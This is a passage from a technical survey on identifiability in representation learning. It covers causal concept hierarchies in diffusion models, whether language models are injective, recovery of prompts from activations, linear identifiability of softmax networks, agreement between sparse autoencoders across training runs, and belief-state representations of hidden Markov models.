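*Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *Beyond the Black Box*, contains a theorem with the opposite causal direction. In its model, abstract concepts cause concrete ones, each concrete concept has its own exogenous noise, and concepts at one level are independent given the level above. Under similar smoothness and variation conditions, the concepts are again identifiable component by component.

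The two models have different implications for the data. Given that an image contains a face, the positions of the eyes and nose are independent in *Learning by Analogy* but can be dependent in the selection model. An extra level of concepts might account for the dependence, as Kong and colleagues suggest in *Learning by Analogy*, but for a fixed set of concepts and levels, at most one of the two descriptions can be right. Each theorem compares a model only with others that satisfy the same assumptions, so neither theorem can establish the direction of causation.

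Practical success does not settle the direction of causation either. The image generator that accompanies *Learning by Analogy* scored 79.28 on a benchmark of complicated prompts, while the model its training started from scored 63.18. The selection model, which assumes the opposite direction, also led to a useful method, described below.

Hierarchies are difficult to identify whichever way the arrows point, because variables in the middle are not directly connected to the observed variables. *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models* (2025) notes that, without structural or parametric assumptions, one can sum such variables out of a model and leave the likelihood unchanged, so the hierarchy fits no better than a model that lacks its middle levels. *Differentiable Causal Discovery For Latent Hierarchical Causal Models* (2024) addresses this by requiring every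 hidden variable to have at least two children with no other parent, a condition similar to that of Dong and colleagues.

### Noise and levels in diffusion models

Kong and colleagues tested the selection model on diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove random noise added to real images. A diffusion model generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it over repeated steps, with the timestep $t$ decreasing towards zero. Heavy noise hides fine detail but leaves broad shapes visible. Kong and colleagues therefore treat the network's features at $t = 899$ as abstract concepts, those at $t = 500$ as intermediate ones, and those at $t = 100$ as fine detail.

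These models contain randomness, unlike a forward pass of a language model. The sampler in the experiments adds fresh noise between steps, so random draws separate the features at $t = 899$ from those at $t = 500$. Within each denoising pass, however, the noisy image, the timestep and the text determine every activation, so two features in the same pass have no noise of their own. Even between passes, the sampler adds noise to the image, not to individual concepts. If an "eye" feature and a "face" feature respond to the same patch, the same draw disturbs both, so their noise is not independent.

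Kong and colleagues trained one SAE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for each of the three timesteps. Each SAE had 5,120 directions, of which ten could be active at once. They recorded which directions were most active in each of 10,000 samples and ran the PC algorithm on the resulting binary table. In the graph for a picture of a cat, a direction at $t = 899$ covers the whole face, one at $t = 500$ covers its centre, and two at $t = 100$ cover the eyes and the mouth.

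To check that noisier steps hold more global concepts, they measured how much of the image the most active direction covers. They also switched that direction off and compared the new image with the original:

| Timestep | Share of the image covered | Pixel change when switched off | Perceptual change when switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 899 | 0.53 | 0.070 | 0.220 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
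| 100 | 0.27 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The hierarchy predicts this pattern, but the last two columns are weak evidence for the hierarchy. A change at $t = 899$ passes through many more denoising steps than a change at $t = 100$, so it has more opportunity to spread, whatever the direction represents. Switching off random directions of the same size would show how much of the difference is due to the number of steps. The first column avoids this problem, but the intermediate and fine levels hardly differ there.

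Another experiment varied the number of active directions at $t = 500$ on 100 generated images of pandas. On average, ten directions covered 48% of the image, four covered 26% and a hundred covered 37%. The overlap between directions was also lowest with ten, at 0.089, and highest with a hundred, at 0.235. Moderate sparsity thus gave the most readable graph, though readability does not show whether the concepts are the true ones.

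The directions are useful for controlling what the model generates. When Kong and colleagues suppressed directions related to nudity, the rate at which a detector found nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.25% on one benchmark and from 98.7% to 0.66% on another, while ordinary images matched their prompts as well as before. They report the best results on all four benchmarks, but their figures show other methods ahead on two.

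Steering also provides evidence about the direction of causation. Strengthening the whole-face direction changed the cat's entire face and its fur, while strengthening an eye direction changed only the eyes. In the selection model, eyes are a cause of the face, so intervening on the eyes should normally change the face, and intervening on the face should leave the eyes alone, which is roughly the reverse of what happened. The result does fit the downward sampling process, since the computation at $t = 899$ comes before the one at $t = 100$ and can influence it. Kong and colleagues could consistently reply that selection describes the photographs and that the network only implements the sampling, but then the arrows from parts to wholes would not be causal arrows inside the network.

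### From causes of images to features of the network

In an appendix, Kong and colleagues distinguish the "true latent variables", which are factors of the real-world process, from the features a network learns. They argue that if the data have a sparse causal graph and the learning objective enforces sparsity, the learned features are "provably equivalent to the true latent variables".

The theorem compares two generative models that produce the same distribution of images. To apply it to a network, we have to show that the network's internal features are the latent variables of such a model, and producing the right images does not guarantee this. A generator could store an enormous collection of photographs and print one at random. Its output could match the distribution of real photographs very closely, but it would have no feature for wheels or faces. We could also rotate the activations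 of one layer and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation, and the network would then produce the same images from different activations.

So the sparsity constraint has to single out the right features, but the experiments use a different constraint from the theorem. The theorem limits how many parents each concept has, whereas the SAE limits how many directions are active at once. A rarely active direction may still connect to every direction at the next level, and a concept with few parents may be active in every image. Kong and colleagues describe the SAE as an approximation to the theorem's condition, but the theorem does not cover approximations. The many coefficients that are exactly zero also violate the density assumption, as in the work of Song and colleagues.

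Steering still shows that the network's later computation responds to these directions. The theorem could not have established this even if all its conditions held. People identify the directions with causes in the world by how the directions look to them.

### Two claims about invertibility

The word "invertible" is similarly ambiguous. Theorems about latent causes usually assume that the mixing function $g$ is invertible, so the data determine their causes. Another claim is that the network $f$ in $h = f(x)$ is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same activation. The activations then determine the input.

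Either claim can hold without the other. The network in the lamp example subtracts 0.3 from a pixel's brightness, so adding 0.3 to the activation recovers the pixel, but the pixel does not determine the lamp. Conversely, suppose a lamp is either on or off and every photograph taken with it on is brighter than every photograph taken with it off. A network that keeps only "bright" or "dark" discards most of the photograph, but its activation determines the state of the lamp. To recover causes from activations, the combined function $f(g(c))$ must map different causes to different activations.

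*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves the claim about activations for standard language models that read text from left to right, with smooth activation functions and a maximum prompt length. If the initial weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution and training consists of finitely many steps of gradient descent, then with probability one any two different prompts produce different activations at their last token.

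The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. It is therefore either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which random weights almost never land on. Nikolaou and colleagues exhibit one choice of weights that separates the two prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that give at least one pair identical activations still form a set of measure zero. They also show that a step of gradient descent cannot move a region of positive volume into such a set. Such weights exist, but someone has to construct them, for instance by giving two tokens identical input vectors.

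They also searched for collisions in six models and found none among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. They then appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations, and found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs per model. Their algorithm recovered the exact text of 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small from the activations at every position of a layer, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. It works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the activation there.

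The theorem treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. A count that is not in the paper shows that Llama-3.1-8B, run at 16 bits per number, is not injective on all prompts. The 4,096 numbers in one of its activations hold 65,536 bits. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activations, and some of those prompts must produce the same activation. Those prompts may all be gibberish that nobody would type.

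### Why injectivity on text is weaker

Identifiability proofs for continuous causes need much more than injectivity. They compare two models by differentiating the map from one model's causes to the other's, which requires smooth functions with smooth inverses. Prompts are isolated points, so a function defined only on prompts has no derivative.

A function can be injective on one set of inputs but not on a larger one. No two whole numbers have the same sine, so sine is injective on the whole numbers, but it is not injective on the real line, where it repeats every 2π. Even on the whole numbers, different inputs can have nearly equal sines. For example, the sine of 0 is 0, and the sine of 355 is about −0.00003.

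Parts of a language model also merge points when their inputs can vary continuously. Layer normalisation subtracts the average from an activation and rescales the result, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) become identical. More generally, a continuous function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one must send some different points to the same place. A 20-token prompt enters GPT-2 Small as 20 vectors of 768 numbers, 15,360 in all, but the last-token activation has only 768. The theorem holds because real prompts occupy only finitely many points of the input space, a condition that von Strauss (2025) calls "crucial" in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*. Continuous inputs form infinitely many pairs, and the set of weights that merge at least one pair may no longer have measure zero. The theorem therefore does not cover the diffusion models above, and Nikolaou and colleagues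 leave its extension to vision models as an open problem.

In LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or after rounding activations to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits. For the hardest pairs of prompts, the distance between activations per differing token also shrank as the prompts grew longer. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions after rounding weights to 4 bits, but that is a milder test because the activations can still take many values.

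Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, looked for inputs to GPT-2 in the continuous space between tokens. For each position, they adjusted an input vector until its activation approached the target, then tested the tokens nearest to that vector. They fully recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts with 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps. Some searches matched the activation closely but still ended at the wrong token. Słowikowski and Majewski take this as a sign of flat regions, where quite different input vectors give nearly the same activation. A smooth inverse would be extremely sensitive to small errors in such regions, and no smooth inverse exists at a point where the function is completely flat in some direction.

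## When trained networks agree with each other and with the world

Most of the theorems so far concern whether the hidden variables of a data-generating process can be recovered from the data. Another group shows that, under certain conditions, two trained networks that give the same outputs must also have the same activations, up to a simple transformation. These theorems need no exogenous noise or generative model, so they apply to deterministic networks. But they imply nothing about the world without additional assumptions about where the data came from.

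### Two definitions

Statistical identifiability is agreement between optimal training runs, and structural identifiability is agreement with the latent causes. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson and colleagues let both hold approximately, within a tolerance $\epsilon$. If $f$ and $f'$ are the functions from inputs to activations that any two optimal runs learn, statistical identifiability requires a simple transformation $T$ with

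$$\|f(x) - T(f'(x))\| \le \epsilon$$

for almost every input $x$. Structural identifiability requires $\|T(f(x)) - c(x)\| \le \epsilon$ for every optimal run, where $c(x)$ stands for the latent causes of the input.

Invertible linear maps are a generous choice for $T$. Rotations and reflections are stricter, and reorderings with changes of sign are stricter still.

If every run matches the causes, the runs also match each other. The converse does not hold, because every run might learn the same wrong description of the data.

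### Why equal outputs give linearly related activations

Many classifiers and language models compute the probability of a label $y$, which may be a category or the next token, from the last activation $f(x)$ and a learned vector $w_y$ for each label:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_y^\top f(x))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{y'}^\top f(x))} .$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that two such networks with equal output probabilities have linearly related last activations. The proof compares each label with a reference label $y_0$. The denominator is the same for both, so it cancels in their ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

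$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = (w_y - w_{y_0})^\top f(x) .$$

A second network with activation $f'(x)$ and label vectors $w'_y$ has the same probabilities, so it has the same log-ratios:

$$(w_y - w_{y_0})^\top f(x) = (w'_y - w'_{y_0})^\top f'(x) .$$

Each label gives one such equation. If the activations contain $M$ numbers, we pick $M$ labels and collect their difference vectors as the columns of square matrices $L$ and $L'$. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and if both matrices are invertible,

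$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad A = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top .$$

The matrix $A$ is the same for every input. The proof does not involve latent causes. It treats each network as a fixed function, and the only probabilities in it are the networks' outputs.

For example, suppose there are three labels and each network's activation is two numbers. The difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first network, and (1, 1) and (1, −1) in the second. If the log-ratios for a photograph are 3 and 1, the activation must be (3, 1) in the first network and (2, 1) in the second. If they are 5 and −1, the activations must be (5, −1) and (2, 3). In both cases, the first network's two numbers are the sum and difference of the second network's.

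The requirement that $L$ and $L'$ be invertible is called the diversity condition. It requires at least $M + 1$ labels, a minimum that GPT-2 small easily meets with about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions. If the example had only two labels, it would give a single equation, and the first network could hold 3 followed by any number.

The same freedom exists whenever a network carries information that doesn't affect its output. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) appends an arbitrary quantity $q(x)$ to the representation and gives it no weight in the output. The predictions stay the same, but the representation might now contain information it previously discarded, such as the background of a photograph. Predictions therefore establish a property of the representation only if every representation under consideration that gives those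 predictions has the property. The diversity condition rules out this construction by leaving no spare dimension for $q(x)$.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops the diversity condition and allows networks of different sizes. The activations of two language models with equal next-token probabilities are still linearly related, but only after we project them onto the part that affects those probabilities. Researchers often find parallel differences in language models. For example, the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest". The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, such a pattern holds either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none. But if part of a model's activations doesn't affect the output, two differences may be parallel in the part that does and not in the full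 activation.

### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Real training runs never give exactly the same probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) shows that the theorem no longer holds if "equal" is replaced with "nearly equal", as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio between two distributions, weighted by the probabilities of the first, and it is zero if they are identical. Minimising the usual training loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the data to the model.

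Improbable labels cause the problem. Suppose one network, given a photograph of a cat, assigns "chair" a probability of one in a million and "spaceship" one in a billion, and another network swaps the two probabilities. The KL divergence between them is only 0.000007, but the log-ratio of "chair" to "spaceship" is 6.9 in one network and −6.9 in the other. The proof by Roeder and colleagues uses such log-ratios without weighting them by the labels' probabilities, so $f$ and $f'$ can differ greatly even when the KL divergence is small.

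Nielsen and colleagues construct an example with two networks. In the first, each label has its own direction, and the activations of inputs with that label cluster around it. The second shuffles the directions among the labels and moves each cluster along with its label. Every input still gets the right label, but the clusters have different neighbours, and for some shuffles no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Lengthening the label vectors makes both networks more confident. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the networks fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a measure of linear similarity that runs from 0 to 1 never exceeded 0.001. If every input has a single correct label, both networks can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss.

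Similar shuffling appeared in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In one run the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a linear similarity of only 0.55.

This pair shows that equally good networks can have different representations, but it does not illustrate the theorem well. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, larger than any in the constructed series, so their outputs were not close. The activations also had only two dimensions, which leaves few ways to arrange ten clusters without overlap.

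Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance that compares log-probabilities directly. If two networks are within $\epsilon$ of each other, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most $2M\epsilon$. Since the dissimilarity is never much above 1, the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, or about 0.00065 for $M = 768$ dimensions. The CIFAR-10 pair was 1.55 apart. On simpler synthetic tasks, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations.

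Nelson and colleagues compared two runs of Pythia-160M and expressed the average error as a fraction of the diameter of the cloud of activations. The error was 0.150 after the best rotation and rescaling, and 0.131 after the best linear map. For a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of images, the errors were 0.109 and 0.036. Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of language models as "excellent", but the results fit the theory less neatly. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues predicts a linear relation for language models, yet allowing any linear map, rather than only rotation and rescaling, reduced the Pythia error very little. It reduced the autoencoder error much more, although the theory below predicts a rotation for autoencoders.

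### Earlier layers, and a first step to the world

Interpretability researchers usually study layers well before the last one, where later layers can undo almost any change to the representation. For example, one network might compute a number $a$ where another computes $a^3$ and later takes the cube root. The two networks give the same output for every input, but no linear map relates $a$ to $a^3$. Even networks without any nonlinearity can have different hidden layers and the same outputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) analyses deep linear networks that compute the same function with the lowest possible error. Their hidden layers can still differ in what a linear decoder can read from them and in how sensitive they are to noise.

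Nelson and colleagues restore agreement by limiting how much the later layers distort distances. They assume that when two nearby activations are a distance 1 apart, the resulting outputs are between $1/(1+L)$ and $1+L$ apart. If $L$ is zero, the later layers preserve distances. Two networks with the same outputs then have activations with the same distances between them, so one set of activations is a rotated, reflected or shifted copy of the other. For larger $L$, this holds up to an error of at most

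$$\epsilon = K\sqrt{2L + L^2},$$

where $K$ does not depend on the network. The cube root violates the assumption because it stretches the gap between 0 and 0.001 to a gap of 0.1.

The bound loosens quickly as distortion grows. A distortion of 1% gives an error of up to $0.14K$, and a distortion of 10% gives up to $0.46K$. If the output of the later layers does not depend on part of the activation, no finite $L$ works. A classifier that gives almost the same output for all cats comes close to this. Nelson and colleagues note that the assumption is hard to test in practice, although common training techniques push networks towards it. In small autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, where they could control the distortion of the later layers, reducing it brought separate runs closer together.

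The step from agreement between runs to latent causes also assumes that the function that turns causes into data roughly preserves distances. This is true for images of a white square moving sideways on a black background, because each small step turns the same number of pixels white on one side and black on the other, wherever the square is. It is not true for the lamp example, because many combinations of lamp and surface give the same pixel.

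They also assume that the causes are independent and non-Gaussian, and that an autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly. The path from causes to data to activations then roughly preserves distances, so the activations are close to a rotated copy of the causes, and ICA can find the rotation.

On four image datasets with known causes, ICA raised an autoencoder's average score for keeping causes in separate coordinates from 0.39 to 0.65. The best specialised method scored 0.59. But the comparison used the known causes to choose each method's settings. Locatello and colleagues had found no reliable way to choose settings without knowing the causes, so these scores are best-case results.

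### Treating the world as a second network

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, reach latent causes by a shorter route. They assume that each class $y$ has a vector $v_y$ of length one, and that the causes of an example from that class are a point on a sphere, drawn from

$$p(c \mid y) \propto \exp(\kappa\, v_y^\top c) .$$

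The constant $\kappa$ sets how tightly the points cluster around $v_y$. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid c) = \frac{\exp(\kappa\, v_y^\top c)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\kappa\, v_{y'}^\top c)} .$$

This is the formula for the network's output, with $c$ in place of $f(x)$ and $\kappa v_y$ in place of $w_y$. The proof by Roeder and colleagues therefore still works when the world replaces the second network. If the data determine $c$, a perfectly trained classifier has the same probabilities as the world. Its log-ratios are then also the same, so $f(x) = Ac$ if there are enough well-spread classes.

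In simulations that matched these assumptions, a linear map from the activations explained 99.8% of the variance of five causes, 97.2% for ten and 82.1% for twenty. With very tight clusters it explained only 65.5%. When Reizinger and colleagues broke the assumption about the distribution, the variance explained fell to 85.4% with Laplace clusters but stayed at 99.6% with Gaussian ones. The derivation suggests this is because Gaussian clusters of equal spread also give log-ratios that are linear in $c$, whereas Laplace clusters do not.

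The evidence from photographs is less direct. Human annotators had noted properties of the images, and linear decoders could predict many of these with above-chance accuracy from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Decoders could also predict a few of the properties, such as whether an image was unusually dark, from the raw pixels or from an untrained network. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the annotated properties are probably not the true latent causes.

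Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, assume the log-linear formula directly, $p(y \mid c) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wc)$, where softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities in the formulas above. They then ask how many dimensions the network needs. Let $n'$ be the number of independent combinations of causes that affect the label, which is the rank of $W$ after centring its rows. If the last activation has at least $n'$ dimensions, every optimal network has

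$$f(x) = Ac + \nu(c),$$

where $\nu$ is a part that the output ignores and that can depend on the causes in any way. The label-relevant part is linear.

If the activation has fewer than $n'$ dimensions, the best network is generically nonlinear. A linear network would have to ignore some combination of causes that affects the labels, so its predictions would stay the same when that combination changed the true probabilities. Making the representation nonlinear could improve those predictions. Zhou and Klindt confirmed the threshold with $n' = 8$. Nonlinear networks predicted better than linear ones below eight dimensions, and both were almost perfect with eight or more. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions, so it may be below its own threshold.

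### Language models and discrete concepts

Text often leaves its causes uncertain. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, therefore drop the requirement that latent causes be exactly recoverable from text. Their causes are discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, with any causal relations between them. The last activation of a perfectly trained language model is then approximately

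$$f(x) \approx A \begin{pmatrix} \log p(c_1 \mid x) \\ \vdots \\ \log p(c_\ell \mid x) \end{pmatrix} + b,$$

where $c_1, \dots, c_\ell$ are all the possible combinations of concept values. The activation contains probabilities of causes given the text, the subject of the next section, in place of the causes themselves.

The number of combinations $\ell$ grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, so an activation with 768 numbers cannot hold a separate probability for each. Many different sets of probabilities could give the same activation.

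The approximation also requires the context and the next token together to almost determine the concepts, and it depends on two conditions about how much individual tokens reveal. One of them requires the tokens that satisfy the diversity condition to imply almost the same probabilities for the concepts. This is awkward because the activation encodes changes in the relative probabilities of tokens. If "goal" and "penalty" implied nearly the same probabilities for the concepts, the concepts could hardly change the relative probability of the two words, except in situations that rarely produce either.

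The three theorems share most of their premises:

| | Reizinger and colleagues | Zhou and Klindt | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data determine the causes | Exactly | Exactly | Almost, given the next token as well |
| Effect of causes on labels | Log-linear, because causes cluster around class vectors | Log-linear by assumption | Any form, within the limits on what tokens reveal |
| Dimensions and labels | As many dimensions as causes, and many well-spread classes | At least $n'$ dimensions | At least one more suitable token than dimensions |
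| Training | Global optimum, unlimited data | Global optimum, unlimited data | Global optimum, unlimited data |
| Last activation | Linear in the causes | Linear in the causes, plus a part that the output ignores | Approximately linear in log-probabilities of concept combinations |

The most doubtful of these premises is that causes have a log-linear effect on labels. Suppose people label a room as comfortable or uncomfortable, and the log-odds of "comfortable" are $9 - (T - 21)^2$, where $T$ is the temperature in degrees Celsius. If a perfectly trained network has one number in its last layer, that number will be the squared distance from 21 degrees, up to scale and a constant. It will be the same at 15 degrees as at 27. We could save the theorem by calling the squared distance the latent cause, but the network would still not represent the room's actual temperature.

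The earlier derivation shows that this is a general limitation. Since $L^\top f(x)$ is the list of log-ratios, the last activation is a linear transformation of the output's log-odds whenever the diversity condition holds. It is linear in the latent causes only if the log-odds are. The theorems prove that a perfect predictor must have this linearity if the world does, but whether the world does is an empirical question.

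### From mixtures to individual causes

Even if $f(x) = Ac$, each number in the activation may mix many causes. Zhou and Klindt give two sets of conditions under which the causes can be separated.

The first set applies when there are exactly as many neurons as causes and every cause affects the labels. The causes are positive and follow independent exponential distributions within each class, and the neurons' activations cannot be negative. Among equally accurate networks whose activations vary by the same amount within classes, training selects the one with the smallest average squared activation. Each neuron then responds to exactly one cause.

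For example, suppose a single class has two independent causes, each with mean 1 and variance 1. Neurons that copy one cause each have an average squared activation of 2, for a total of 4. Neurons that compute $0.8c_1 + 0.6c_2$ and $0.6c_1 + 0.8c_2$ have the same variance as the copies but a higher mean, 1.4, so their total is 5.92. Mixing positive causes raises the total because their means add up. If the causes had mean zero, mixing them this way would not change the total.

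In Zhou and Klindt's experiments with five causes, the average correlation between neurons and their matching causes was 0.994 when all the conditions were roughly met. It fell to 0.049 when they flipped the sign of each cause at random half the time. Training also needed weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, to reach the optimum reliably. Only three of ten runs without it passed a correlation of 0.90 within a million updates, while all ten did with enough of it.

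The second set of conditions allows more causes than dimensions, provided few causes are active at once. Suppose the label depends on three causes only through two numbers, $Ac$, where

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the network holds (2, 2). If exactly one cause is active, it must be the third, with a value of 2, since the other columns point along the axes. If two may be active, the first and second could each have a value of 2 instead.

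When at most one cause is active, we can recover three causes from a network whose output depends on two numbers. No linear decoder could do this, and the network can produce its output without computing the three causes separately.

Two explanations with at most $k$ active causes differ in at most $2k$ places. If both fit, $A$ must send their difference to zero. Recovery is therefore unique if every set of $2k$ columns of $A$ is linearly independent. In the example, any two columns are independent, so this condition holds for $k = 1$. It fails for $k = 2$ because the first two columns add up to the third. Zhou and Klindt prove that the combinations of causes with no effect on an optimal network are exactly those with no effect on the labels, so the network's matrix meets the condition if the world's matrix does.

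This guarantee assumes that $A$ is known, but an SAE also has to learn its columns. In a simulation with sixteen causes and eight dimensions, sparse decoding of individual activations recovered the causes almost perfectly, while ordinary linear regression explained about half of their variance. Dictionary learning without access to the causes reached an average correlation of about 0.86 when one cause was active, and less when two or three were. Finding the dictionary was still difficult, even though the data satisfied the sparsity conditions in all these cases.

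Zhou and Klindt also looked for signs that existing systems recover causes. They reasoned that if individual units capture causes in two systems, the more interpretable units in one should have closer counterparts in the other. This held for all twelve comparisons between four vision models, and more weakly for language models. Between two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, neither statistically significant. These tests measure agreement between systems, which could result from shared data or architecture.

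### Do sparse autoencoders agree across runs?

Two SAE runs can disagree even if they learn the same dictionary. With the three columns above and up to two active directions, one SAE might encode (2, 2) as (2, 2, 0) and another as (0, 0, 2). In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can be equally accurate but activate different directions for the same input.

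They also give conditions that rule this out when reconstruction is good. The main condition is that the directions activated by any two inputs, taken together, must be nearly perpendicular to one another. The three columns violate it because the two codes for (2, 2) differ by (2, 2, −2), which the dictionary maps to zero.

To measure agreement, they trained SAEs repeatedly on the same data with different random seeds. Each SAE had 4,096 directions, of which 40 were active at a time. They matched the directions of two runs and recorded the average cosine between partners, which is 1 for identical directions. They also divided the number of active directions that the runs shared by the number active in either. The synthetic data came from a true sparse dictionary, and the real data were activations from Pythia-160M. Each row of the table adds a change to the one above:

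| Type of SAE | Synthetic: cosine | Synthetic: overlap | Pythia: cosine | Pythia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative coefficients allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With a penalty on overlapping directions | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With a more powerful encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

For the standard SAE on Pythia, a cosine of 0.813 is an angle of about 36 degrees, and an overlap of 0.398 means roughly 23 of the 40 active directions match. Allowing negative coefficients raised the number of matches to about 31. On DINOv2, an image model, the best overlap was 0.585.

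The more powerful encoder made the runs agree almost perfectly on synthetic data but reduced agreement on Pythia, even though it reconstructed Pythia's activations better than any other version. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation difficulties. Alternatively, Pythia's activations may not come from a sparse dictionary of this size, in which case there may be many good approximations and no single best one.

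They call agreement a prerequisite for recovering any true concepts, since two different dictionaries cannot both be the true one. Disagreement is therefore strong evidence against an SAE, but agreement is much weaker evidence for it. In the colour and shape example, the sparsity penalty favours the four composites in every run, so all the runs could agree perfectly on "blue square" and "red circle" even though the network uses colour and shape.

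## Networks that compute beliefs about hidden causes

Data often do not determine their latent causes, although most theorems about latent causes assume that they do. In the lamp example, a pixel of brightness 0.4 could come from a lamp of strength 0.8 or 0.5. A deterministic network has the same activations in both cases, so nothing it computes from the pixel can equal the lamp's strength in both.

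It can, however, compute the probability of each lamp strength given the pixel. Suppose that lamp strength and reflectance are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. For a pixel of 0.4, the probability that the lamp is stronger than 0.7 is 39%, and its expected strength is about 0.65. The lamp's strength is random, but these figures are an exact function of the pixel, so a network needs no noise of its own to compute them.

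A posterior is a distribution over causes given the data. When the data arrive as a sequence and the cause is a hidden state that changes over time, the posterior at each step is called a belief state. The term does not imply that a network believes anything in the ordinary sense.

### Updating a belief one token at a time

A hidden Markov model (HMM) describes a sequence of tokens as the output of a process with a hidden state. At each step, the process emits a token and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each token $x$ has a matrix $T^{(x)}$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. If the row vector $\eta$ lists the current probability of each hidden state, then after seeing $x$ an ideal observer has the new belief

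$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of the token, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the update with the Zero-One-Random process, which repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit. In state $S_0$ it emits 0 and moves to $S_1$. In $S_1$ it emits 1 and moves to $S_R$, where it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to $S_0$. With the states in the order $S_0, S_1, S_R$, the matrices are

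$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An observer who does not know where in the cycle the sequence begins starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is 0, the process was either in $S_0$ and is now in $S_1$, or in $S_R$ and is now in $S_0$. The joint probabilities of these cases and the token are 1/3 and 1/6, and dividing them by their sum gives the belief (1/3, 2/3, 0). If the next token is 1, the observer knows that the process is now in $S_R$, because of the two possible states, only $S_1$ can emit a 1.

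| Tokens so far | Belief $(S_0, S_1, S_R)$ | Probability that the next token is 0 | Probability that the token after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1 |

The forecast for the next token is the same at the start, after "10" and after "01", but the beliefs about the hidden state differ, and so do the forecasts for the token after that. After "10", the hidden state is $S_0$ half the time and $S_1$ half the time. A network that has read "10" cannot determine which state it is, but it can represent the two probabilities.

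Training on next-token prediction favors networks that distinguish these three cases. A recurrent network carries a single state forward from token to token. If that state held only the forecast for the next token, the network could not predict the token after that well. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that the state of an optimal recurrent network must contain all the information from the past that helps predict the future. The argument is weaker for transformers, the architecture of most language models, because they can recompute the belief from earlier tokens.

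### A fractal in the activations

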